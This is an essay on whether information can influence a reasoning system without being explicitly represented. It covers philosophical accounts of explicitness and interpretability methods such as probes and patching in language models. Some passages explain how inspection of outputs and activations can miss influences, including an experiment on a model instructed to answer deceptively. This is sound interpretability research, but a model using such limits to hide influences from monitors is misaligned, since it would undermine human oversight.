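# Whether information can shape a reasoning system that does not explicitly represent it

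## The question and the terms it needs

Someone at sea level writes a recipe for soft-boiling an egg in three minutes and doesn't mention altitude. At 5,000 feet the same egg may take five minutes, according to Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation Guide*, because lower air pressure makes water boil at about 203°F instead of 212°F. Cake batter rises faster in thin air and can collapse before it sets, so for baking above 3,500 feet, Flores and Davies, in *High-Altitude Cooking*, recommend raising the oven temperature by 25°F and cutting five to eight minutes from every half hour. A roast needs no change. Altitude is therefore in the sea-level egg recipe in some sense, even if its author never thought about air pressure, because the author tried a few cooking times in a kitchen near the coast and kept the one that worked.

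The question is whether information can shape what a reasoning system concludes when nothing in the system represents that information. Philosophers have asked this about minds and ordinary computer programs, and it now matters in practice for language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People check these systems by reading what they write, asking them for their reasons, or looking for revealing patterns in their internal numbers. If information can affect a model's answers without being represented, all of these checks could miss it.

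### Four terms

Information here means any content that a sentence could express and that a system carries in some way, such as that water boils at 212°F. The content may be false. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), the philosopher Robert Cummins chose this usage over Fred Dretske's, which requires information to be true. The looser usage is needed for cases like an egg recipe based on a boiling point of 212°F. That figure is wrong in Denver, but it still determines the recipe's cooking time. Cummins's main example, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a chess program that keeps bringing its queen out early although it never forms a goal of doing so. Cummins calls information "inexplicit" when a system has it but no structure in the system has that content.

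A representation is a state or symbol inside the system that stands for something. The word "Denver" in a message can be one, and so can a pattern of numbers in a network. A representation is explicit if the system can use it as a premise in its reasoning. There is some dispute about exactly what this requires.

Information influences a conclusion if the conclusion would have differed had the information differed. This test varies the information the system carries, rather than the state of the world. A recipe's three-minute cooking time stays the same when the recipe is carried up a mountain. But if its author had developed it in a mountain kitchen, the time would have been different, which shows that altitude influenced the recipe. A fact that a system takes for granted can therefore be dangerous, because the system carries on as before when the fact changes.

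A report is a statement that a system makes about its own state or about what led it to an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes information as reportable if the system can put it into words on request. A report can be true without being introspective. A cook who says "I allowed for the altitude" may remember doing so, or she may have just inferred from general knowledge that she must have. A report is introspective only if it depends on the inner state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

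### Three cases

Suppose three cooks in Denver each leave a note on how to boil an egg. The first writes that at this altitude it takes five minutes. The second works out the extra time needed for the altitude but writes only "five minutes". The third has never thought about altitude. He also writes "five minutes", because he learned it from his grandmother, who had found by trial what worked in that kitchen.

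These are the cases to keep apart: information that the system states, information that it represents but does not state, and information that it does not represent at all. The cook who did the sum and the cook who copied his grandmother leave identical notes, so nobody can tell from the paper which kind of cook wrote it. The difference shows when things change. Move both to Miami, and the one who reasons from altitude goes back to three minutes, while the grandson overcooks his eggs until a few bad breakfasts teach him otherwise. (Altitude did shape his note. It did so through the grandmother's trials, long before he picked up a pen.)

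In a language model, information is stated if it appears in the text the model writes. It is represented but unstated if some internal state stands for it while the model works and no sentence conveys it. It is unrepresented if no such state occurs and the information acts only through the way the model operates. Most experiments on language models concern information that is represented but unstated. The strict form of the question concerns unrepresented information, so evidence of an unstated representation does not answer it.

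### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Training sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. The model makes mistakes on a vast number of examples, and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. After training the weights stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones for every question.

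Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that the model has in front of it when it answers make up its context: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the developer. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of such models, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Each layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the context, and a block known as an MLP then transforms what is there and often retrieves facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at layer n is

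hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Aₙ + Mₙ

where hₙ is the list after layer n, Aₙ is what attention adds and Mₙ is what the MLP adds. Nothing replaces the list wholesale. After any layer it equals the token's starting numbers plus everything that the layers so far have written into it. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token on the strength of the scores, appends it to the context, and the process starts again for the next one.

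A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input. They can represent things that appear in neither the question nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The model had to complete the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Decoding tools, which translate activations into words, ranked "spiders" highest in layers 22 to 24, body parts such as "legs" and "claws" from layer 25, and "eight" by layer 29. The prompt does not contain the word "spider", and the model could complete the text without writing it.

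Many recent models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Because the chain of thought consists of tokens, it becomes part of the context, and anything in it counts as stated. It differs from the activations. The model runs a full pass through all its layers for each token of written reasoning, and each pass outputs only that one token.

### Where information can sit

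The context is the easiest place to inspect because anyone can read it. Activations are harder to inspect and last only while the model processes the input.

A model's weights store information from training. Barez and colleagues review work which found that MLP blocks act somewhat like a lookup memory for facts, and some editing methods change a fact by changing the weights of the blocks that store it. The model may or may not represent this stored information when it answers a question. If a user asks for the capital of France, the weights may produce activations that stand for Paris, and then the model represents the information while it answers. But a model that learned to cook from sea-level recipes could answer "three minutes" when asked how long to boil an egg, with no activation that stands for altitude, because its weights link eggs directly to that number. We have to look at the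 particular computation to know whether the information is represented.

The software around a model can also shape its reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. A search tool that returns only pages from the past year partly determines what the model can conclude, even if nothing in the context mentions the cut-off. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next choice.

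Some information lies entirely outside the system. Cummins holds that, except in a few degenerate cases, the information we credit a system with lies partly in its environment. For example, the word "boil" in the recipe specifies a temperature of 212°F only in a kitchen where the air pressure is 14.7 pounds per square inch, so the environment supplies the rest of the instruction.

### Reading a state and changing it

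Since activations are only numbers, researchers need tools to find out what information they carry. One of the most common is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a single piece of information in activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on many statements she knows to be true or false, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to sort the true statements from the false. If it then sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth.

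The model may not use that information, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review of the method, observes that early work largely assumed it did. Information can remain in the model without being used because the layers of a language model add to the residual stream, so what an early layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it, even if no later component reads it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that activations have so many dimensions that a probe may pick up a spurious correlation, and that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

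Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see whether the output changes. The simplest kind alters a word in the prompt. Inside the model, researchers can delete a component of an activation, copy in a component recorded on a different input (patching), or add a chosen direction to the activation (steering). When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. *J-Space* reports that when Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. If they had only decoded the word "spider", the pattern could have been a by-product of the computation. The changed answer is strong evidence that the model was using the pattern to get its answer.

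An experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. The team told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and took a published probe that reads truth from the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to rank the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 200 features on each list had 22 in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 such features flipped 27%. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The study was small, with one main model and one task. The gap narrowed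 to 12% against 8.5% when the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, but the order of the results held in every run.

The opposite error also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied how vision transformers, image-processing relatives of language models, count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that handle the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count there.

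Interventions can also miss information that a model relies on. Barez and colleagues note that models often carry the same information in several places, so changing one copy may leave the answer unchanged. They also say that it is a misuse of probes to conclude from a poor score that a model does not encode a property. This is a serious difficulty for the strict question, because showing that a model resembles the grandson in Denver requires showing both that altitude affects its answers and that nothing inside it stands for altitude. A probe that fails to find altitude does not establish the second point.

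## What makes information explicit

To show that nothing in a system represents altitude, we first need to know what would count as representing it. Clear cases of representation are usually called "explicit", and philosophers and psychologists have proposed at least five tests for explicitness. The tests agree on easy examples. If a cook reads "this kitchen is at 5,000 feet" on a card, changes her cooking times because of it and mentions it when asked, she has the information explicitly under every test. The tests disagree on harder cases, such as people who follow the grammar of English but can't state its rules, or a network that spreads one fact over thousands of numbers.

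### A symbol with that content

The simplest test of whether a system represents information explicitly is whether it contains a symbol with that meaning. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, describes this as the natural view for systems that work with formulas. If we have a well-behaved theory of what formulas mean, we can point to one and say that it explicitly encodes a particular content.

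The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter version. Pierre Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) reports that Fodor wanted the symbol to carry its information by its own form, much as certain letters in a certain order make up the word "Denver" on any page. He thought that a mental state causes other states because of its form, so a thought can affect other mental states only if its form carries its content.

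Brains don't seem to store information this way. As Steiner points out, no single neuron is reserved for your grandmother. A brain spreads each content over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many contents. The strengths of the connections between neurons fit this kind of storage even less well, because one set of connections holds many pieces of knowledge in the same place. Steiner argues that such background knowledge can steer a network from one state to the next without being tokened. (To token a content is to produce an instance of a state that has it, as writing "Denver" produces an instance of the word.) If he is right, Fodor's claim that only explicit contents have causal effects is false.

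Steiner also requires a structure, but his requirement is looser. On his definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a given moment if a distinct physical structure that has the function of carrying that content occurs in it. The structure may share neurons with other structures, as long as it doesn't coincide completely with another one, since nobody could then give it a single meaning. A pattern of activity spread across a network can meet this definition, but connection strengths do not, because each helps to store many contents at once.

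### How quickly the system can use it

Kirsh (1990) begins *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* with calculation. Someone who works out the cube root of 125 moves from a description that isn't explicitly about 5 to one that is. Both expressions refer to the same number, so we can't explain what the calculation achieved by looking only at what the symbols refer to. Kirsh calls computation a process of making implicit information explicit, and on his account explicitness depends on how quickly a system can access the information and use it.

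His cut-off is constant time. In computing, an operation takes constant time if it doesn't slow down as the data grows. Opening a book at the first page takes constant time, but finding a particular sentence generally takes longer in a longer book. Steiner lists the four conditions that result. The symbols must be easy to separate from one another, and it must be trivial to identify each one and its meaning. The system must be able to read them in constant time, within its span of attention. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.

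This makes explicitness relative to the user. The 17th root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5, and someone who has memorized the powers of 5 can retrieve that answer as fast as other people read the numeral. Kirsh later made explicitness a matter of degree, measured by how much computation a given creature needs to extract the information.

Kirsh had claimed that our ordinary intuitions about "explicit" and "implicit" are confused and even inconsistent, but Robert Hadley argued in 1995 that Kirsh hadn't shown this. Hadley also thought the constant-time test far too strict, because it would disqualify virtually every sentence of natural language. Longer sentences take longer to read, so under this test "At this altitude an egg takes five minutes" would not be explicit about eggs, although it is a clear example of saying something explicitly.

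The objection is strong against a cut-off but much weaker against the graded version, on which a sentence is less explicit the more work it takes to understand. The drawback of the graded version is that there is no point at which information becomes explicit.

Other writers dropped the requirement for a symbol. Steiner reports that the philosopher Andy Clark ranks information by how easily a system can use it and in how many ways, so knowledge stored in connection strengths can count as explicit. Steiner objects that this fails to distinguish information a system could use from information it is using. By Clark's standard, a language model might have the capital of France explicitly in its weights while it translates a poem about horses. This makes the standard hard to apply when asking what shaped a particular answer. Steiner adds that the standard excludes much of what the visual system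 works out, because the rest of the mind can't access it, even though it seems to be physically present and to have effects.

*Explicitness with psychological ground* (Fernando Monge Martínez, 1998) gives an intermediate account. It sets three conditions that preserve a structural requirement, treats explicitness as a continuous scale, and draws support from psychological studies of how people acquire knowledge. On such a view, "∛125" and "5" can both be symbols for a number even though one is more explicit than the other.

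### What it can combine with

A third test is the role the information plays in reasoning. Cummins says a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if the system can use it as a premise and revise it in response to evidence. His chess program's representation of the pieces' positions meets both conditions, because the program reasons from it when choosing a move and updates it when the opponent moves. If the program also runs an instruction to bring the queen out early, it can't use that instruction as a premise or revise it in response to evidence, however many games it loses by following it.

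In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) similarly distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which are psychological states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but viewers don't know that the shift is why they see depth.

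Stich distinguishes beliefs from such states in two ways. We can normally become conscious of our beliefs and report them, and our beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a rule of grammar is stored in your head, and you believe that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who shares this belief and also believes that English has the rule will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. You won't, because the stored rule only helps you understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical.

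In another example, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical pictures of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched picture but couldn't say why. Stich says that if one of these men also noticed that her earlobes were larger in that picture, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger. The information about her pupils affected how attractive he found her but not his other reasoning.

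Gilbert Harman had argued that states like these are beliefs. He held that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that a perceiver uses that stimulation in inference as one uses beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may well reach that far down, but he denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He asks whether the traditional boundary between beliefs and these other states marks a difference in how they behave. Stich's position is stronger, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that combine freely.

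When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a language model, they showed that the model used the pattern in one inference. To meet Stich's test, the model should also use the same pattern to reach other conclusions, such as whether the animal is an insect. Anthropic's work on the J-space, the part of a model's activations made up of concepts it is poised to put into words, includes tests of this sort.

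### What the system can say

Psychologists usually judge whether knowledge is explicit by asking people about it. In a 2009 encyclopedia entry, Kirsh gives the prevailing definition, under which knowledge is explicit if suitable questions can elicit it and the person can bring it to consciousness and express it in words, and implicit otherwise.

Kirsh thinks explicit information need not be limited to what people can put into words. A dancer who remembers a step may have to show it, and most people can indicate where a sound came from only by pointing. Some people can recall a lock's combination only while turning the dial. All of them can produce what they know on demand, so it seems odd to call their knowledge implicit.

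Being able to say something isn't enough to make the information explicit either. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence about police who are policed by police and themselves police police. Most people can repeat it long before they can work out what it means.

Hess's photographs raise another problem for testing by report. If an experimenter asks about the girl's pupils, some of the men may look again and notice the difference. Stich thinks the question then leads them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she already had. So a correct answer doesn't show that the information was reportable before anyone asked. The same caution applies to a language model, because a question about its reasons becomes part of its context and changes the activations that follow.

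### Content, attitude and holder

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (1998), the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner say that a system explicitly represents a fact if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. The system must also be able to enter a different state when the fact doesn't hold or when the system has no view. Anything else that must be true for the system to know the fact, but that no state indicates, is implicit.

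Knowing a fact involves a content, an attitude to that content (such as knowing it or guessing it) and somebody who holds the attitude. A man who knows that the animal in front of him is a cat may represent more or less of this explicitly. At the least explicit level, he has only a state for "cat", and the situation settles which animal it concerns, as in a game where players name whatever they are shown. At the next level, he represents "this is a cat", which picks out an individual and gives it a property. To tell a real cat from a pretend one, or from a cat that was there yesterday, he needs something like "it is a fact that this is now a cat". The content is then fully explicit, but he may still not represent that he knows it rather than guesses it. He can also represent that the fact is known without representing that he is the one who knows it. Everything is explicit only when he represents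 "I know that this is a cat".

Dienes and Perner argue that the levels come in this order, so a single representation that makes a higher level explicit must also make the lower ones explicit. They use the scheme to explain subliminal perception. When the word "butter" flashes too briefly for people to notice, they become more likely to list butter when asked to name milk products, but they can't say which word appeared. On this account, they have a state for "butter" but none that represents a word having just appeared on the screen.

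Steiner objects that the scheme's definition doesn't settle whether connection strengths count, since they may also have the function of indicating how things are in the world. It is also unclear where implicit content stops. Dienes and Perner say that calling someone a bachelor implicitly conveys that he is unmarried. But it equally commits the speaker to his not being a vegetable and to his having cells that contain DNA. If all of that is implicit in the word, calling a content implicit tells us very little about what influenced anyone's thinking.

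### Three hard cases

The tests come apart more clearly on examples that nobody designed them for. In the first, a system holds the sentence "The kitchen is at 5,000 feet" in encrypted form, along with the key, but hasn't decrypted it. In the second, a system has the number 3003 only as 3 × 7 × 11 × 13. In the third, a linear probe can read a fact from a network's activations. A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

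s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, and training the probe sets the w's and b. The probe outputs yes if s is above zero and no otherwise.

| Test | Encrypted sentence | 3003 as prime factors | Fact read by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol with that content | Yes on the loose view, doubtful on Fodor's | An expression for the number, but no numeral | Not on Fodor's view; on Steiner's, only if the pattern has that function |
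| Quick use | No | Depends on the question and the user | Easy to read, but perhaps not by the network |
| Role in reasoning | None until decrypted | Yes for divisibility, after some work for size | Unknown without interventions |
| Verbal report | Only after decryption | The factors at once, the numeral later | Unknown without asking |
| Content, attitude, holder | Content arguably, attitude and holder no | Components yes, the whole number no | Perhaps only a property |

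Whether the encrypted sentence has structure depends on the cipher. If each letter stands for another letter, the words are still there in order, and even Fodor could find the sentence's parts. A modern cipher mixes the text so that no part of the result corresponds to "kitchen". On the looser view, the result is still a symbol, because the key can be used to recover its meaning. But the encrypted sentence plays no part in the system's reasoning. A system that believes ovens should be hotter above 3,500 feet won't turn up the heat because of it, and if the system learns that the kitchen is really in Miami, the encrypted text won't change. Nor does anything mark the sentence as one that the system takes to be true, since a file of known falsehoods could look the same.

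Which form of a number is more explicit can depend on what we want to know. Anyone who sees 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 can tell at once that the number is divisible by 13, but has to multiply to find out whether it is more than 3,000. The reverse is true for someone who sees "3003". Practice also matters, since a person who knows that 7 × 11 × 13 is 1001 gets to 3003 almost immediately.

The probe is the case that matters most for language models, and the one these tests settle least. A weighted sum takes very little computation, and a network's own layers compute many of them, so a later layer could pick up the fact in one step. The experiment on Gemma showed that it doesn't necessarily do so. Even when a researcher's probe extracts the information easily, that doesn't show that the network can use it, as Kirsh's standard for explicitness requires, or that the pattern has the function of carrying the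 fact, as Steiner's requires.

Dienes and Perner's levels also include distinctions that a probe can miss. Suppose a probe for falsehood responds while a model reads a page of a story containing several claims. The model may represent falsehood without linking it to any of the claims, much as people can have a state for "butter" with no record of having seen the word. Or it may represent that a character thinks a claim is false. Distinguishing these possibilities requires further experiments that vary the claims and the characters separately.

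### Five properties under one word

These disagreements are hard to settle by choosing the best test, because the tests pick out different properties, each of them real:

- Information is tokened if a state that stands for it occurs in the system at the time.
- It is quickly usable if the system can get at it with little further computation.
- It is combinable if it can join with many other pieces of information to support new conclusions.
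- It is revisable if evidence against it can change it.
- It is reportable if the system can express it when asked.

Information can have some of these properties without the others. The shift between Julesz's dot patterns is tokened in the visual system and quickly usable for seeing depth, but it isn't combinable or reportable. What a model knows about France may be quickly usable while it translates a poem, although nothing tokens it at that moment. A schoolboy who has memorized "E = mc²" can report it without being able to draw any conclusions from it. A man with a fixed delusion may reason from it fluently and talk about it at length, yet no evidence will change it.

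"The model was implicitly influenced by altitude" could therefore mean several things. It may mean that the model had a state for altitude and reasoned from it but didn't mention it, in which case reporting failed but the other properties may have been present. It may mean that the state affected cooking times and nothing else, just as the enlarged pupils affected only the men's judgment of the girl's looks. Or it may mean that no state for altitude occurred. Finding such a state and showing that the answer depends on it would refute only the last of these. Anyone who says that information influenced a system implicitly therefore has to specify which of the five properties was missing.

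## How information can be present with nothing standing for it

Dennett describes a chess program designer who complained to him about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because opponents could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But Dennett noted that none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

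A chess program might bring its queen out early because it has a rule for bringing out whichever piece has the highest rating at the time, which at that stage is the queen. The code would never mention queens, but the running program would form the goal of bringing out its queen, and that goal is a representation like any other. Cummins sets this case aside, asks what it could mean for a program to have the information without ever forming the goal, and finds three answers.

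### The order of the steps

A program for finding faults in circuits might check the power supply first and move on to the capacitors only if the supply works. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it has the information that the power supply works, because it couldn't have got there otherwise, but its memory may not record this. Cummins calls this information control-implicit because it lies in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Almost every program has some, and programmers rely on it constantly.

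A chess program could bring its queen out early without representing any plan to do so. Suppose it considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the pawns, and looks at queen moves only if no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Suppose also that its designer was thinking of the middle and end of the game, and so made the program score aggressive moves highly. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces' moves score badly and the program soon turns to the queen, even though the order in which it considers pieces seems a good way to keep the queen at home. The program is in effect treating every other move as too timid, though it doesn't represent that judgment either.

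Software that runs AI agents can carry information in the same way. Suppose a company's pipeline tests new code and starts a deployment agent only if every test passes. The agent's context contains the code and an instruction to release it, but doesn't mention the tests. When the agent starts work, the pipeline has the information that the tests passed. Then an engineer changes the pipeline so that it also starts the agent when the tests time out. The agent goes on releasing code as before, including code whose tests didn't finish.

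The agent might still represent the tests. A language model told to release some code could infer that somebody has tested it, and an activation might then stand for that conclusion. The pipeline carries the information either way, because the order of its steps doesn't depend on what the model infers.

### Directions to a house

Cummins's second kind of inexplicit information depends on the surroundings. Suppose he gives you directions from your house to his that use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions carry information about where he lives, since following them gets you there. If they took you to the bus depot instead, he says, you could rightly complain that he gave you the wrong information. But they don't state where his house is, and you may follow them without ever forming any idea of its location.

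Cummins says you couldn't deduce the location from the directions and your own address. If he also gave you directions of this kind to his friend Paul's house, you couldn't tell from the two sets whether he and Paul lived in the same place. You would have to follow them on the ground or on a sufficiently detailed map, and then the streets or the map would supply the information the directions leave out. He calls this information domain-implicit.

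Directions can depend on their surroundings in less obvious ways. "Opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" works if you usually set out after seven and the neighbors are home by half past six, with their cars parked out front. On an evening when the Chevy's owner works late, you may end up in the wrong place.

Cummins imagines a chess program with some rather poor tactics for controlling the center of the board. Good opponents tend to answer them in similar ways, until the program can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Nobody intended this, and perhaps nobody noticed it. Cummins remarks that early use of the queen is really the opponent's goal, but he still counts it as a flaw in the program. The program carries this flaw in the way the directions carry the location of his house, except that the flaw depends on how opponents reply rather than on how the streets are laid out.

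In *Thought without Representation* (1986), John Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never travel or hear from anyone elsewhere and have no name for the place where they live. When one of them looks outside and says "It's raining", the others shut their windows and cancel their picnics. The statement is true only if it is raining in Z-land, yet no word in it names Z-land, and Perry sees no need for an idea of Z-land in the speaker's thought either. He calls the place an unarticulated constituent. The Z-landers' thoughts concern Z-land because that is where they see the weather and act on it.

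Philosophers disagree about how to describe such thoughts. Perry distinguished what a thought is about from what it concerns, and Esnaola argues that some of Perry's readers wrongly assumed a thought can't both be about something and concern it. On Esnaola's reading, Perry held that the place is part of what makes the thought true or false. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) finds the arguments for a hidden place in "It's raining" inconclusive at best, and holds that the sentence's meaning is neutral about location.

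Whichever side is right about what the sentence means, the Z-landers' plans depend on the weather in Z-land, although nothing in their heads stands for Z-land as a place. If they got telephones, they would have to start keeping track of places, because a caller might be talking about rain somewhere else.

### Rules a system runs

When a toaster won't start, most of us recall that appliances don't work unplugged and conclude that we should check the plug. A repairer checks the plug without going through this reasoning. Cummins describes the repairer as having a rule, "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", where the rest of us have a belief and reason from it. A system that has the rule should be faster than one that reasons from the belief, and should make different mistakes.

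A computer can store the repairer's rule in memory to consult, which Cummins accepts as knowledge of what to do, or it can run the rule as an instruction in its program. If a chess program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", it will behave as if it believed that the queen should come out early, but it only runs the instruction and doesn't represent it.

The instruction is written in a file on the disk, but Cummins answers that the file is a representation only to the interpreter, the separate software that reads the code and carries it out. The chess program has no access to the file. If an engineer built the same program directly into a circuit, it would play the same chess without any file.

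A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that a neural network could make only legal knight moves without any internal feature that stands for the rule. A collection of circuits and rough heuristics might together produce the moves. The argument comes from Dennett, who thought some knowledge must work this way, because a system that looked up every rule would need further rules for using what it found.

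The post also discusses AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which chooses chess moves by searching through possible continuations. Some facts about the strength of a position can be read from its network. But if AlphaZero chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no state that stands for the reason. Some variable presumably records the chosen move, but it represents only the decision. The author accepts that there is a lot of evidence that networks represent many things explicitly, but argues that a complete list of a network's features might still leave out some of what the network can do.

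Human vision may take facts for granted in this way as well. When an object turns in front of you, each eye receives a series of flat images, and countless shapes that bend and stretch as they move could have produced the same series. The vision scientist David Marr suggested that a system that recovers solid shape from such images must assume that objects are rigid and piecewise smooth. He didn't suppose that anything in the animal represents this assumption. The system's procedure gives the right shape when the assumption is true, but otherwise it may fail to produce an answer, or the viewer may see an illusion.

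### A base rate that nobody stored

A medical test makes the difference between storing a fact and merely relying on it easy to calculate. Suppose the test detects 90% of people who have a disease and wrongly gives a positive result for 9% of people who don't. A positive result is then ten times as likely for someone who is ill, because 0.9 ÷ 0.09 = 10. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds of illness by ten:

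odds after a positive result = 10 × odds before

System A stores the base rate of the disease among patients, which is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. After a positive result, A calculates odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2%. System B has only the rule "if the result is positive, output 9.2%". The two systems give the same answer for every patient.

Now suppose the disease spreads until 20% of patients have it. Once someone enters the new rate into A, it starts from odds of 1 to 4, gets 10 to 4, and outputs about 71%. B still outputs 9.2% because it has nowhere to put the new rate. B also can't use the old rate for anything else, such as estimating how many of the next 1,000 patients are likely to be ill, which A can do. Nor can B report the base rate its answers depend on.

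Someone who knows the test can recover that base rate from B's rule. A probability of 9.2% is odds of about 10 to 99, and dividing by ten to undo the effect of the test gives 1 to 99, or 1%. But B doesn't contain the facts about the test that this calculation requires. If a positive result multiplied the odds by only five, the same rule would imply a base rate of about 2%. The information that the base rate is 1% is therefore in the rule and the test together, much as the location of Cummins's house is in his directions and the streets together.

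Whether the 1% base rate influenced B depends on where B's rule came from, so recovering the 1% from the rule doesn't show that it did. If B's designer calculated 9.2% from the base rate, then a base rate of 20% would have led her to write 71% instead, so the base rate shaped every answer B gives. If she picked 9.2% at random, anyone who knows the test could still recover 1% from the rule, but the base rate would not have influenced B's answers.

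### Is it only a disposition?

Cummins compares the chess program to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it. We could say that the band follows the rule "if pulled, then stretch", but it represents that rule only in a degenerate sense. Likewise, he says, the program runs its queen rule, and running the rule amounts to having a disposition to bring the queen out early. One could object that we need only describe the disposition. If B is disposed to output 9.2% after a positive result, it may add nothing to say that B also has information about a base rate.

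The positive result and the rule fully explain each answer B gives, so the 1% base rate isn't an additional cause. But the base rate explains why B has this rule and not one with 71% in it, and we can use it to predict when B's answers will go wrong. A description of B's disposition alone leaves out both the rule's origin and the conditions under which it fails. A rubber band also has a disposition, to stretch, but its stretching isn't right or wrong about anything.

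A rubber band can also pass the test used in this defense. Suppose someone tries bands of many sizes on a jar and keeps the one that holds the lid on. The size of that band carries information about the jar, and if the jar had been wider, they would have kept a bigger one. Even simple objects can carry this kind of information, so carrying it doesn't make something a reasoner. B is a more interesting case only because its rule produces a conclusion.

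Kirsh raises a related objection to Marr's example, which is that rigidity may be just a success condition of the visual procedure, something that has to be true for it to give the right shape. The visual system presumably didn't learn that objects are rigid. Instead, natural selection favored the procedures that worked best. But Kirsh points out that Noam Chomsky's universal grammar, a set of constraints on all human languages, might also be a product of selection, and Chomsky still held that it shapes how children learn to speak. Kirsh asks why rigidity shouldn't be given a similar causal role.

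Rigidity can be both a success condition and an influence, but some success conditions are not influences. Suppose a clinic in Lagos buys System B. B's answers there will be right only if 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, so that rate is a success condition of using B in Lagos. But the Lagos rate played no part in producing B's rule, so B does not carry information about patients there, even if the rate happens to be 1%. Rigidity, however, did influence selection if Kirsh's account is right, because selection would have favored another procedure in a world where most objects were not rigid.

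If we ignore these distinctions, we can attribute information even to very simple systems. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about any system that can keep itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new input arrives. The observer assigns a set of possible environments to each internal state, and treats the system as believing that its environment is in the set assigned to its current state.

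This works for a doorstop. It has only one state, so the observer gives it a single belief that never changes, roughly that the door is in one of the positions where it ought to be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. So the useful test is whether the belief we attribute changes with the system's internal state. By that test, attributing a belief about the base rate to B is as trivial as attributing one about the door to the doorstop, because no state of B corresponds to a different base rate. A, by contrast, has a different state for each base rate it might store.

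Cummins would not say that B has the belief, because B can't use the base rate as a premise or revise it. For the same reason, he denies that the chess program believes or knows that it should bring its queen out early. He also rejects the compromise that the program has "procedural knowledge" of its own instructions, since nobody says that rubber bands know how to stretch. But he insists that by running the rule, the program has information that a sentence could express, and that this information explains what the program does. The information is present in whatever physical facts let the program run the rule.

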